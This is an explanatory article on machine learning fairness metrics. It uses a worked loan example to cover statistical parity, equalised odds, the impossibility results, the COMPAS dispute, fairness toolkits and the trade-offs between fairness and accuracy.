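# Fairness metrics in machine learning development and their trade-offs with accuracy, privacy and accountability

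## Fairness metrics explained through one loan example

Fairness metrics are numbers that compare how a machine learning model treats different groups of people. Most models assessed this way classify or score individuals. They are trained on past cases, such as who repaid a loan, did well in a job or was arrested again, and then predict the same outcomes for new people. Lenders, employers and courts act on those predictions. To check for unfair treatment, developers group people by a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, and compare the model's decisions and mistakes across the groups.

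No single number can show whether a model is fair. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe fairness as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination, but nobody can compute fairness from that description. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. Developers have to choose among many formulas, nearly all of which start from the same small table of right and wrong decisions.

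### The table of decisions

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A: approved | Group A: refused | Group B: approved | Group B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 270 | 30 | 160 | 40 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 160 | 30 | 270 |
| Total | 310 | 190 | 190 | 310 |

An approved applicant who would repay is a true positive (TP), and an approved applicant who would not is a false positive (FP). A refused applicant who would repay is a false negative (FN), and a refused applicant who would not is a true negative (TN). A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay, which is 300 of 500 (60%) in group A and 200 of 500 (40%) in group B.

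A real lender knows less than this table shows, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Any metric that separates refused applicants by whether they would have repaid therefore relies on an estimate or an experiment.

### What each metric compares

| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 86% | 86% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 62% | 38% |
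| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 87% | 84% |

Accuracy is the same for both groups because the model makes 70 mistakes in each, and accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Group A has 30 wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals, while group B has 40 wrong refusals and 30 wrong approvals. A developer who compared only accuracy would report no difference between the groups, even though they differ in every other row of the table.

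The simplest fairness metrics compare selection rates. The statistical parity difference (also called the demographic parity difference) is the gap between them, here 62 − 38 = 24 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, here 38 / 62 = 0.61. This ratio grew out of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how it became a general convention in fairness research. The name can mislead because disparate impact in law is a whole doctrine, which a ratio does not capture, as *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues.

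Both measures are practical because they don't require knowing who would have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason so many legal and professional frameworks rely on statistical parity. However, the measures cannot distinguish a bad model from a real difference in repayment. A model that made no mistakes would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67, which is still below the 0.8 threshold.

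Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) addressed that objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* by comparing people who have the same true outcome. Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates, here 90 − 80 = 10 percentage points. The model therefore turns away one in ten good borrowers in group A and one in five in group B. The stronger condition, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates. A perfectly accurate model satisfies both conditions.

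The average odds difference is the mean of the absolute values of the two gaps, (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 points. Some authors average the signed gaps instead, including Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. With signed gaps, a model that favoured group A by 10 points among good borrowers and group B by 10 points among bad ones would score zero, the same as a model with no gaps.

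A model can also meet one of the two conditions of equalised odds and fail the other. *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions* (Alves, Bernier and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy hiring example with seven men and five women, in which the false positive rate is 50% for both sexes but the true positive rate is 60% for men and 33% for women. The survey also describes conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates only among people who match on some legitimate factor, such as job experience, so whoever chooses the legitimate factors has a large influence on the result.

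Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. It is 87% in group A (270 of 310) and 84% in group B (160 of 190). Equal precision across groups is called predictive parity. Because approved applicants from group B are slightly less likely to repay, the lender could argue that the model is, if anything, a little lenient towards group B. A good borrower from group B could use the same table to argue the opposite, because the model refuses good borrowers from group B twice as often as those from group A.

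### Why the metrics cannot all be equal at once

When base rates differ between groups, it is arithmetically impossible for a better model to close all of these gaps together.

Write p for a group's base rate and N for its size. The group has pN members who would repay, so the number of true positives is the true positive rate times pN. It has (1 − p)N members who would not, so the number of false positives is the false positive rate times (1 − p)N. Precision fixes the ratio between the two counts, since false positives divided by true positives equals (1 − precision) / precision. Substituting and rearranging gives

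false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate.

For group A, the three factors are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, 40 / 270 ≈ 0.148, and 0.9. Their product is 0.20, which matches the table.

Now suppose the lender gave both groups the same precision and the same true positive rate. The last two factors would be identical, and only p / (1 − p) would differ, at 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B. Group A's false positive rate would therefore be 2.25 times group B's. For instance, if group B had group A's precision and true positive rate, its false positive rate would be 8.9%, compared with 20% for group A. Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and concluded that predictive parity and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ.

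At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, for models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 70%, about 70% repay. The other two are that the average score of those who would repay, x, is the same in both groups, and that the average score of those who would not, y, is too. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x). With the loan figures, y must equal both 1.5(1 − x) and 0.67(1 − x). The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. Unless prediction is perfect, all three conditions can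 hold only if the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, and that the result applies to human judges as well as software.

Statistical parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is its base rate p times its true positive rate, plus (1 − p) times its false positive rate. If both groups had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, the model would approve 62% of group A and 48% of group B. This 14-point gap is the difference in base rates (0.2) multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.7). It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often. Bargh and colleagues give an example of the latter using invented mortgage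 data with base rates of 33% and 10%. A classifier that picks 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group satisfies both metrics, but is no better than random selection.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how specialists in educational and employment testing ran into conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s. A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, made the problem widely known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the tool had rated 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as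 low risk. In *Response to ProPublica*, the tool's maker, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that a higher-risk label meant much the same thing for both races, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with that label went on to reoffend.

The two sides were dividing the same people by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who make up 45% of all Black defendants who did not reoffend but 37% of all Black defendants labeled higher risk. The 349 white defendants it wrongly flagged make up 23% and 41% of the corresponding white totals. (A positive prediction harms the person here, whereas in the loan example it helps.) Chouldechova observed that because the base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool with equal precision had to have error rates that differed to some degree. *ProPublica's COMPAS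 Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36% to 45%. Correcting it changes precision but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The theorems take base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a designer who can also adjust the consequences of each classification may be able to equalise the groups' base rates, and with them both precision and error rates. But if good conduct is systematically harder for one group, this works only when those consequences differ between groups. For a lender, that would probably mean offering each group different loan terms, which looks like another form of the original problem.

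Matsui Smola and Smola prove that passing any finite list of group metrics cannot establish that a model is fair, even when base rates are equal, because the groups' data can always differ in some way the list doesn't check. Their standard is strict, since it counts any difference between the two distributions as a violation, including differences nobody would mind. Still, their result is a good reason to choose metrics for the harm at issue and to be wary of treating a long list of passed metrics as evidence of fairness.

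### Group fairness and individual fairness

The metrics so far all measure group fairness by comparing averages across groups. These averages can look right even when particular people fare badly. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could meet statistical parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group.

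Individual fairness starts from the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. The usual formal version is a condition on every pair of applicants:

distance between their predictions ≤ L × distance between their relevant features,

where L is a constant that limits how quickly predictions may change as applicants become less alike. If L is 2 and two applicants differ by 0.02 on the lender's scale of income and debt, their scores may differ by at most 0.04. The condition does not mention groups at all, so a lender can check it without knowing anyone's race or sex, an advantage that *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) sets against the risk that subgroups still end up with unequal results.

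The hard part is defining the distance between applicants, which determines who counts as similar. If the chosen features reflect past discrimination, treating similar applicants consistently perpetuates it. One variant avoids having to define similarity by comparing each applicant with a hypothetical applicant who differs only in the sensitive attribute. A model that doesn't take the attribute as an input automatically passes this test, even if it can infer the attribute from a postcode.

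Group and individual fairness can conflict. If the lender requires equal selection rates while scores run higher in group A, it will have to approve some applicants from group B and refuse near-identical ones from group A. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) says the conflict disappears when the two groups have similar distributions of features. For when they do not, it describes a compromise that requires similar treatment only between members of the same group. This drops the comparison across groups, which is probably the one a rejected applicant cares about most. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) calls the two ideas complementary. They do catch different faults, but a lender whose groups differ still has to decide how much of each to give up.

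### The Pareto frontier

When two aims conflict, it helps to set aside any model that is worse than another available model on one aim and no better on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier. Suppose the lender trains three alternatives to its current model, again with invented results.

| Model | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 86% | 24 points |
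| Second | 85% | 14 points |
| Third | 84% | 17 points |
| Fourth | 81% | 5 points |

Nobody should choose the third model, because the second is both more accurate and more even. The other three form the frontier, and a lender can't choose between them by arithmetic alone. Moving from the current model to the second lowers accuracy by one point and narrows the gap by ten. Moving from the second to the fourth lowers accuracy by another four points and narrows the gap by another nine.

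The frontier depends on which models are available. If the lender searched harder and found a fifth model with 86% accuracy and a gap of 12 points, the current model and the second would both drop off the frontier, and most of the apparent loss of accuracy from making the model fairer would disappear. A frontier drawn only from the models the lender has trained can therefore overstate the conflict between accuracy and fairness.

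Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates can never be less than the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the loan model, the sum is 24 + 10 = 34 points and the minimum is 0.2 × 70 = 14 points. In principle, a model could tell good borrowers from bad ones equally well with far smaller gaps, though the lender's data may not be rich enough to produce it. They also used two income datasets and the COMPAS data to test three kinds of method that try to remove group information from the data before a model learns from it. No result fell below the minimum, and most models had larger gaps than their predictive power required.

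### What a trade-off would mean

Fairness trades off against accuracy when narrowing a gap between groups produces more wrong decisions overall, because the lender refuses more people who would have repaid or lends to more who will not. Fairness could conflict with privacy if the lender trained its model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result, and the gaps between groups then widened. The two could also conflict before training, since the lender cannot measure a gap between races without knowing or guessing each applicant's race. Accountability requires an identifiable party to explain the decisions, show evidence for them and put wrongs right, and adjusting decisions to make them fairer can make that harder. For example, Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising odds sometimes settles a borderline case at random, which a lender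 may find hard to explain to a refused applicant.

Researchers disagree about how often making a model fairer reduces its accuracy. Some hold that it does, because any constraint on a model that already predicts as well as it can must make it predict worse. Others think the loss is usually avoidable, since developers rarely reach the best possible trade-off and can often find a model that is just as accurate and less unequal. A third group argues that metrics alone do not make developers accountable, because reporting a metric does not oblige anyone to answer for a decision or correct it.

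## What fairness toolkits compute and which metrics reveal trade-offs

Developers usually compute these metrics with free Python libraries, which take a model's decisions and return the figures for each group. According to *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the two most popular in 2024 were IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. Three smaller toolkits offer features that those two lack or handle less well. Aequitas produces audit reports for policymakers, fairkit-learn searches through many models at once, and OxonFair adjusts an existing model to meet almost any group metric.

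### What goes in and what comes out

Fairlearn needs three lists of equal length: the true outcomes, the model's predictions and the sensitive attribute. In the loan example, each list would have 1,000 entries. The library uses the third list to split the other two by group, then applies the developer's chosen metric to each group (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). A lender who asked for selection rates would get 62% for group A and 38% for group B, and could then ask for the difference or the ratio. Fairlearn cannot check the outcomes it receives, so if the lender fills in guesses for the applicants it refused, the library will compute a true positive rate from those guesses.

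AI Fairness 360 also requires the user to specify which outcome is favourable and which group is privileged. It subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other group's, so the gap in selection rates appears as −0.24. The toolkit's launch paper, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), describes metrics that it can compute on the data alone, before anyone trains a model. On the loan data, the difference in base rates is −0.20, so the lender's model has widened an existing gap by four percentage points.

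*Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports that the toolkit treats differences between −0.1 and 0.1, and ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, as fair. The loan model fails on both selection-rate metrics, while its equal opportunity difference of −0.10 is exactly at the lower limit. These ranges are conventions, and a developer who relies on them lets the toolkit's makers decide how large a gap matters.

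The University of Chicago released Aequitas in 2018, and policymakers can use it through a web page without writing code. They upload the decisions and choose a reference group, and the tool divides every other group's rates by that group's. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, give the example of a tolerance of 0.8, which means a ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The choice of rate can decide the result. In the loan example, two ratios that describe the same 70 rejected borrowers give opposite results. Group B's true positive rate is 0.89 times group A's, which passes, but its rate of wrong refusals is 20% against 10%, a ratio of 2, which fails badly.

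Early users of Aequitas complained that they could not tell which metric suited their problem. Its makers responded with a "fairness tree", a diagram that leads from the type of decision to a metric. The tree points to false positives for decisions that could hurt people, such as fines, and to mistaken refusals for decisions that mainly help them, such as housing assistance.

### How the five toolkits compare

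| Toolkit | Fairness metrics | Fairness repairs | Several models at once | More than two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | More than 71 at launch | 9 at launch, later more than 10 | No built-in display | Mostly compares one privileged and one unprivileged group |
| Fairlearn | Any metric, split by group | 5, covering data, training and outputs | Scatter plot of accuracy against fairness | Yes |
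| Aequitas | Selection rates and error rates | None at launch, some by 2024 | Compares disparities across candidate models | Yes, each against a reference group |
| fairkit-learn | More than 70, through AI Fairness 360 | Those of AI Fairness 360 | Plot of the Pareto frontier | As AI Fairness 360 |
| OxonFair | Any metric built from the four counts of right and wrong decisions | 1, highly adjustable | Frontier of adjusted versions of one model | Yes, but slow from five groups |

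Developers who use AI Fairness 360 often merge groups until only two remain. Majumder and colleagues, for instance, divide people by race into white and non-white. Merging can hide a group that fares much worse than the others, as can averaging, which is the default in Oracle's newer library, Guardian AI. Finer groups can reveal larger gaps, as in an example on Oracle's *Fairness Metrics* page. The example model uses Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earns more than $50,000. Its equalised odds gap is 0.12 between men and women, and 0.20 when people are grouped by both sex and race.

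Fairkit-learn trains models of several types with many different settings, then discards those that another model beats. Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* and ran it on the COMPAS data. Seven of about 80 models were on the Pareto frontier. Accepting 63% accuracy instead of 68% raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.69, an option that a developer who trained only one model would not have seen.

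OxonFair starts from one trained model and gives each group its own cut-off score. It tries many combinations of cut-offs and keeps those on the frontier between a chosen fairness metric and a chosen measure of performance. Each added group multiplies the number of combinations. When Delaney and colleagues tested it on a laptop, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups, 0.79 seconds for four and 43 seconds for five.

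The toolkit makes these adjustments on validation data not seen in training. This matters because a model that has memorised its training data makes no mistakes on it, and so shows no gap in error rates between groups. Delaney and colleagues gave Fairlearn a decision tree that had memorised the Adult data. Its equal opportunity difference was zero on the training data and 8.8 points on new people. OxonFair reduced the gap on new people to 1.1 points with the same 81% accuracy. Fairlearn might have done better with a less overfitted tree, since OxonFair's developers ran the test and used default settings.

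### Current releases and generative models

Fairlearn is still under development. Its latest version, 0.14.0, came out on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes list maintenance changes, such as support for a newer version of Python, and nothing for generative models. The latest version of AI Fairness 360, 0.6.1, dates from April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page, and was still the newest on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, in October 2026. *Bita* (2025), which presents a chat assistant for fairness testing, lists broken dependencies and thin documentation among the problems that evaluators of fairness tools often find. A package with no release in more than two years is likely to have more broken dependencies.

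The five toolkits assess classifiers. OxonFair can handle text and images, but only when the model sorts them into categories. If a language model screens job applications and answers yes or no, a developer can fill in the table of right and wrong decisions. But if it writes a reference letter, there is usually no correct answer to compare with, so the older metrics can't be calculated.

Staff at the US health company CVS Health maintain LangFair, which measures the text that a language model generates. Developers start with prompts that match their own use of the model (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, *LangFair*, 2025). The software collects many responses to each prompt and scores them for toxic language and stereotypes. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), which describes the underlying method, uses 25 responses per prompt in its example code. LangFair can also change the group that a prompt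 mentions and compare the responses, for instance to see whether the tone becomes less positive. This resembles the individual fairness test that changes only an applicant's sensitive attribute. The scores depend on other models that rate toxicity or tone, and those models may also be biased.

A newer release of Guardian AI added a measure of whether a language model is more toxic about one group than another, according to Oracle's *Release Notes* (2025). In September 2026, Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026) introduced *FairLMs*, a library that measures and repairs bias in language models. *FairLint-DL* (2026) measures bias in classifiers within the code editor. It trains a stand-in neural network on the developer's data so that they can check for signs of bias before building the real model.

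### Privacy leakage and audit records

None of the five toolkits lists a privacy test among its features. A lender that wanted to check whether a fairness repair had made its model leak more about past borrowers would need other software, such as PrivacyGuard, which Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) built at Meta. PrivacyGuard runs several kinds of attack on a model, including membership inference, used to guess whether a person's record was in the training data, and extraction, used to try to recover the records themselves. Oracle's Guardian AI is unusual in offering both fairness and privacy measurements. Oracle describes one module for fairness metrics and another that estimates leakage through membership inference.

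AI Fairness 360 comes closest to keeping an audit record. Whenever a repair changes a dataset, the toolkit makes a new copy with a link to the previous version and details of the repair, so an auditor could retrace what happened to the data. FairLMs stores the settings behind each result, and Aequitas produces reports that an outside body can request before it accepts a model. For accountability, the lender would still have to record elsewhere who chose the repair, what else they considered and who approved the result.

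### Which metrics reveal a conflict with accuracy

Dozens of metrics are available, and a developer who checks only a few may miss the ones that a repair makes worse. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of metrics matters by applying 12 repairs to small neural networks. The networks were trained on Adult, on COMPAS and on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks. Six of the repairs change the data, three change the training and three change the outputs. The researchers counted a trade-off whenever a repair improved one metric and worsened another.

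On the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, eight of the 12 repairs produced a trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity difference. Only one produced a trade-off between accuracy and the disparate impact ratio, even though both metrics compare the same two selection rates. One possible reason is that the difference can improve while the ratio worsens. If a lender's approval rates fell from 30% and 20% to 12% and 5%, the difference would narrow from 10 points to 7, but the ratio would drop from 0.67 to 0.42. If accuracy also fell, only the difference would show a trade-off, because the ratio would show fairness getting worse too.

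Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that neither statistical parity difference nor average odds difference reliably reveals every conflict between fairness and performance. They measure performance by accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. They report that conflicts appeared mainly through statistical parity difference on Adult and mainly through average odds difference on COMPAS. This contrast disappeared when race was the sensitive attribute, with counts of 15 for each metric on Adult and nine for each on COMPAS.

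To look for causes, they then varied how much of the training data each repair changed, recorded 46 quantities, and used an algorithm to infer which quantities influence which. They counted a metric as a cause of a trade-off if changing it improved one side and worsened the other.

| Fairness metric | Type | Times a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference | Group | 30 |
| Disparate impact ratio | Group | 14 |
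| Statistical parity difference | Group | 13 |
| Theil index | Individual | 42 |
| Causal discrimination score | Individual | 36 |
| Consistency | Individual | 23 |

They therefore recommend average odds difference among the group metrics and the Theil index among the individual ones. The recommendation depends on the assumption that a metric that often turns up as a cause is also informative to watch. That is plausible for someone trying to work out why a repair went wrong, but it does little to show which gap harms applicants most.

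The inferred influences also varied a great deal. The researchers built six graphs, one for each combination of dataset and sensitive attribute, with an average of 138 links each. Only 14 links appeared in all six. Six doctoral students checked samples of the graphs and disagreed with 2% to 10% of the links. Most links therefore looked reasonable to people in the field, but that can't establish that they are correct. A developer with other data or another type of model should treat the ranking as a starting point.

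Ji and colleagues also advise developers to pay more attention to metrics measured on the training data, which account for 107 of the 158 causes in the table. The decision tree in OxonFair's test is a reason for caution, because its fairness gap was zero on the training data but nearly nine points on new data. Training metrics may help explain how a repair works, but developers should judge fairness on people outside the training data.

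Conflicts between metrics are frequent but can sometimes be avoided. When Ji and colleagues used their graphs to choose and combine repairs, the gap in selection rates between the sexes on COMPAS fell from 15.8 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose by one point. On Adult, the gap fell from 17.3 points to 0.1, but accuracy also fell by 1.4 points. Many of the trade-offs they had counted probably came from applying a single repair without tuning it to the data.

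The study also measured privacy, using membership inference attacks from a separate library. On German Credit, average odds difference conflicted with resistance to one of the attacks under three of the 12 repairs, whether the sensitive attribute was sex or age. Statistical parity difference conflicted with it under two. These counts are too small to rank the metrics, but they show that a repair can affect privacy leakage without any fairness toolkit reporting it.

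### The Theil index

Economists use the Theil index to measure inequality of income. In fairness toolkits, a "benefit" takes the place of income:

benefit = prediction − true outcome + 1,

where 1 stands for approval or repayment and 0 for refusal or default. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, a wrong refusal gives 0 and a wrong approval gives 2. If b is one person's benefit and μ is the average benefit, the index is the average over everyone of

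(b / μ) × ln(b / μ),

with the term for a benefit of zero counted as zero. The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit.

Suppose a lender decides on ten applicants and gets eight right. With one wrong approval and one wrong refusal, the average benefit is 1. The eight correct decisions contribute nothing, because ln 1 = 0, and neither does the wrong refusal. The wrong approval contributes 2 × ln 2 = 1.386, and dividing by ten gives 0.139. Other pairs of mistakes give different results:

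| The two mistakes | Accuracy | Average benefit | Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong approvals | 80% | 1.2 | 0.049 |
| One of each | 80% | 1.0 | 0.139 |
| Two wrong refusals | 80% | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The index is more than four times as high for two wrong refusals as for two wrong approvals. It can therefore show that a repair has kept accuracy steady by refusing more good borrowers, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

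The Theil index formula doesn't use group membership, however. The full loan example has 70 wrong approvals and 70 wrong refusals among 1,000 people, which gives an index of 0.097. The result would be the same if every wrong refusal fell on group B. The loan model passes by AI Fairness 360's range for the index, despite a 24-point gap in selection rates. A developer who follows Ji and colleagues' advice needs both metrics they recommend.

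### Metrics that measure much the same thing

Majumder and colleagues examined how many fairness metrics are redundant. They took 30 from AI Fairness 360, of which 26 assess a model's decisions and four assess the data. They computed these metrics on seven datasets for a simple model and two repaired versions of it, with 100 runs of each. They then grouped the metrics that rose and fell together, which produced seven clusters of decision metrics and three of data metrics. Within a cluster, the metrics usually agreed on whether a model was fair.

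Metrics from different clusters often disagreed. Depending on the dataset, between 27% and 73% of the 26 metrics indicated unfair results. One cluster of six metrics rated the results fair in 41 of 42 cases, so a developer would learn almost nothing from passing all six. Majumder and colleagues suggest deciding what type of fairness matters, then computing one metric from each relevant cluster.

Their clusters separate the signed version of average odds difference, in which opposite gaps cancel out, from the version that uses absolute values. The signed version is in the same cluster as statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio. Ji and colleagues probably recommend the signed version, because they computed the metric with AI Fairness 360, which uses the name "average odds difference" for that version. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by reading the gaps in true and false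 positive rates separately.

The two studies also support different conclusions about whether one metric per cluster is enough. Statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio fall in the same cluster, but in Ji and colleagues' experiment on Adult, the first revealed eight conflicts with accuracy and the second revealed one. Metrics that rise and fall together over many runs can still give different results for a particular repair. Using one metric per cluster is a sensible way to shorten a report on a finished model, but it is safer to compare repairs on several metrics from the same cluster. Both studies date from 2023 and cover only classifiers trained on tabular data, so their rankings may not hold for newer kinds of model.

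### Whether a display of trade-offs helps people choose

Johnson and colleagues tested fairkit-learn through a homework assignment for 54 students in an advanced software engineering course. Each student used fairkit-learn, AI Fairness 360 and scikit-learn (a standard machine learning library with no fairness metrics), with a different dataset for each tool. Six groups of students used the tools in different orders. With each tool, the students had to find the most accurate model they could, then the fairest, then the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness. About half had used scikit-learn before, one had used AI Fairness 360 and none had used fairkit-learn.

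The averages below are for the models they chose. Lower is better for the two gaps.

| Tool | Aim | Average odds difference | Statistical parity difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | Balance | 0.190 | 0.242 | 74.7% |
| AI Fairness 360 | Balance | 0.097 | 0.258 | 82.2% |
| fairkit-learn | Balance | 0.086 | 0.229 | 81.5% |
| scikit-learn | Fairness | 0.163 | 0.213 | 73.4% |
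| AI Fairness 360 | Fairness | 0.079 | 0.200 | 81.6% |
| fairkit-learn | Fairness | 0.116 | 0.225 | 78.8% |

On average, students chose more accurate models with either fairness toolkit than with scikit-learn, and those models had smaller average odds differences. Results for statistical parity difference were mixed. It was larger than with scikit-learn when students used AI Fairness 360 to balance fairness and accuracy, and when they used fairkit-learn to aim for fairness alone. The evidence for choosing fairkit-learn over AI Fairness 360 is weaker. When students aimed for balance, fairkit-learn led to slightly smaller gaps and slightly lower accuracy. When they aimed for fairness alone, AI Fairness 360 led to higher accuracy and smaller gaps on both fairness metrics. Those AI Fairness 360 models were also about as accurate as the ones students chose with fairkit-learn for balance, and had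 smaller gaps.

The students' reasoning with scikit-learn may be the more useful result. Of the 25 who used some metric to judge fairness, 21 relied on accuracy or something close to it. Students without a fairness metric were guessing, and they disagreed about how accuracy related to fairness. Eight chose a model because its accuracy was high, and three thought lower accuracy was a sign of fairness.

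A student sample can show whether a tool helps newcomers find better models in an exercise. The journal version of the paper (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which results from students carried over to professionals. That research is reasonable evidence about how easy a tool is to use, but weaker evidence about a lender's staff, who have deadlines and legal duties and whose employer loses money when accuracy falls. The journal version also reports that people who had all the information sometimes failed to choose the fairest model.

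## The view that fairness costs accuracy

In the homework experiment, three students who had no fairness metric took low accuracy as a sign of fairness. This is a poor way to choose a model, since a model can be both inaccurate and unfair, but there is a sound argument that fairness reduces accuracy. Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as well as the data allow. The most accurate rule is then to approve everyone whose chance is above 50%. Approving someone with a 40% chance is wrong six times in ten, and refusing someone with a 70% chance is wrong seven times in ten. A fairness requirement that changes no decisions doesn't affect accuracy, but one that does change them makes the lender approve people who will probably default or refuse people who will probably repay, so accuracy falls.

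### Lowering one cut-off in the loan example

Suppose the model in the loan example has scores of this quality, and the lender lowers the cut-off for group B only. The lender first approves 50 more people, of whom 20 would repay, and then another 70, of whom 10 would repay.

| | Current model | 50 more approved | A further 70 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 85% | 80% |
| Selection rates, A and B | 62%, 38% | 62%, 48% | 62%, 62% |
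| Statistical parity difference | 24 points | 14 points | 0 points |
| True positive rates, A and B | 90%, 80% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 95% |
| False positive rates, A and B | 20%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 40% |

The first step equalises the odds. It adds 20 correct approvals and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls by one percentage point, or ten decisions in 1,000. The second step equalises selection rates, with a net loss of 50 correct decisions because only one in seven of the newly approved people would repay. After this step, the odds are no longer equalised.

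Closing the first 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy by one point, and closing the other 14 lowers it by five. The loss grows because the lender moves on to applicants who are less and less likely to repay.

A real lender would notice the loss more than the accuracy figures suggest. Wrong approvals rise from 70 to 100 and then 160, while wrong refusals fall from 70 to 50 and then 40, but the lender never finds out about the wrong refusals. For lending and hiring, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) therefore uses a measure of loss that ignores rejected applicants.

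Only group B's cut-off moves in this example, so the three points may not lie on the true Pareto frontier. If 35 approved applicants in group A are just above the cut-off and 20 of them would repay, refusing all 35 would narrow the gap in selection rates by seven points and reduce the number of correct decisions by only five. That is a much smaller loss than the one from the second step in group B. The argument still holds on the true frontier, but the loss in accuracy is smaller.

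### Why the best fair rule has a cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender with the best possible scores can build the best fair rule from only the applicant's score and group. Once the lender knows an applicant's true chance of repaying, the other features add no information about whether that person will repay. The lender can therefore replace any rule that uses those features with one that uses only score and group, without changing any group's error rates. A developer can train the most accurate model available without considering fairness, then adjust the decisions afterwards.

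Equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group. Equalised odds is harder to meet because two rates have to match at once. In the loan example, a single new cut-off for group B happened to match both of group A's rates. Usually no pair of cut-offs does this well, and the lender has to decide some borderline cases at random, which makes its decisions worse in the group it can predict better.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, to estimate how fairness metrics would affect a lender's profit. Their hypothetical lender profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under statistical parity.

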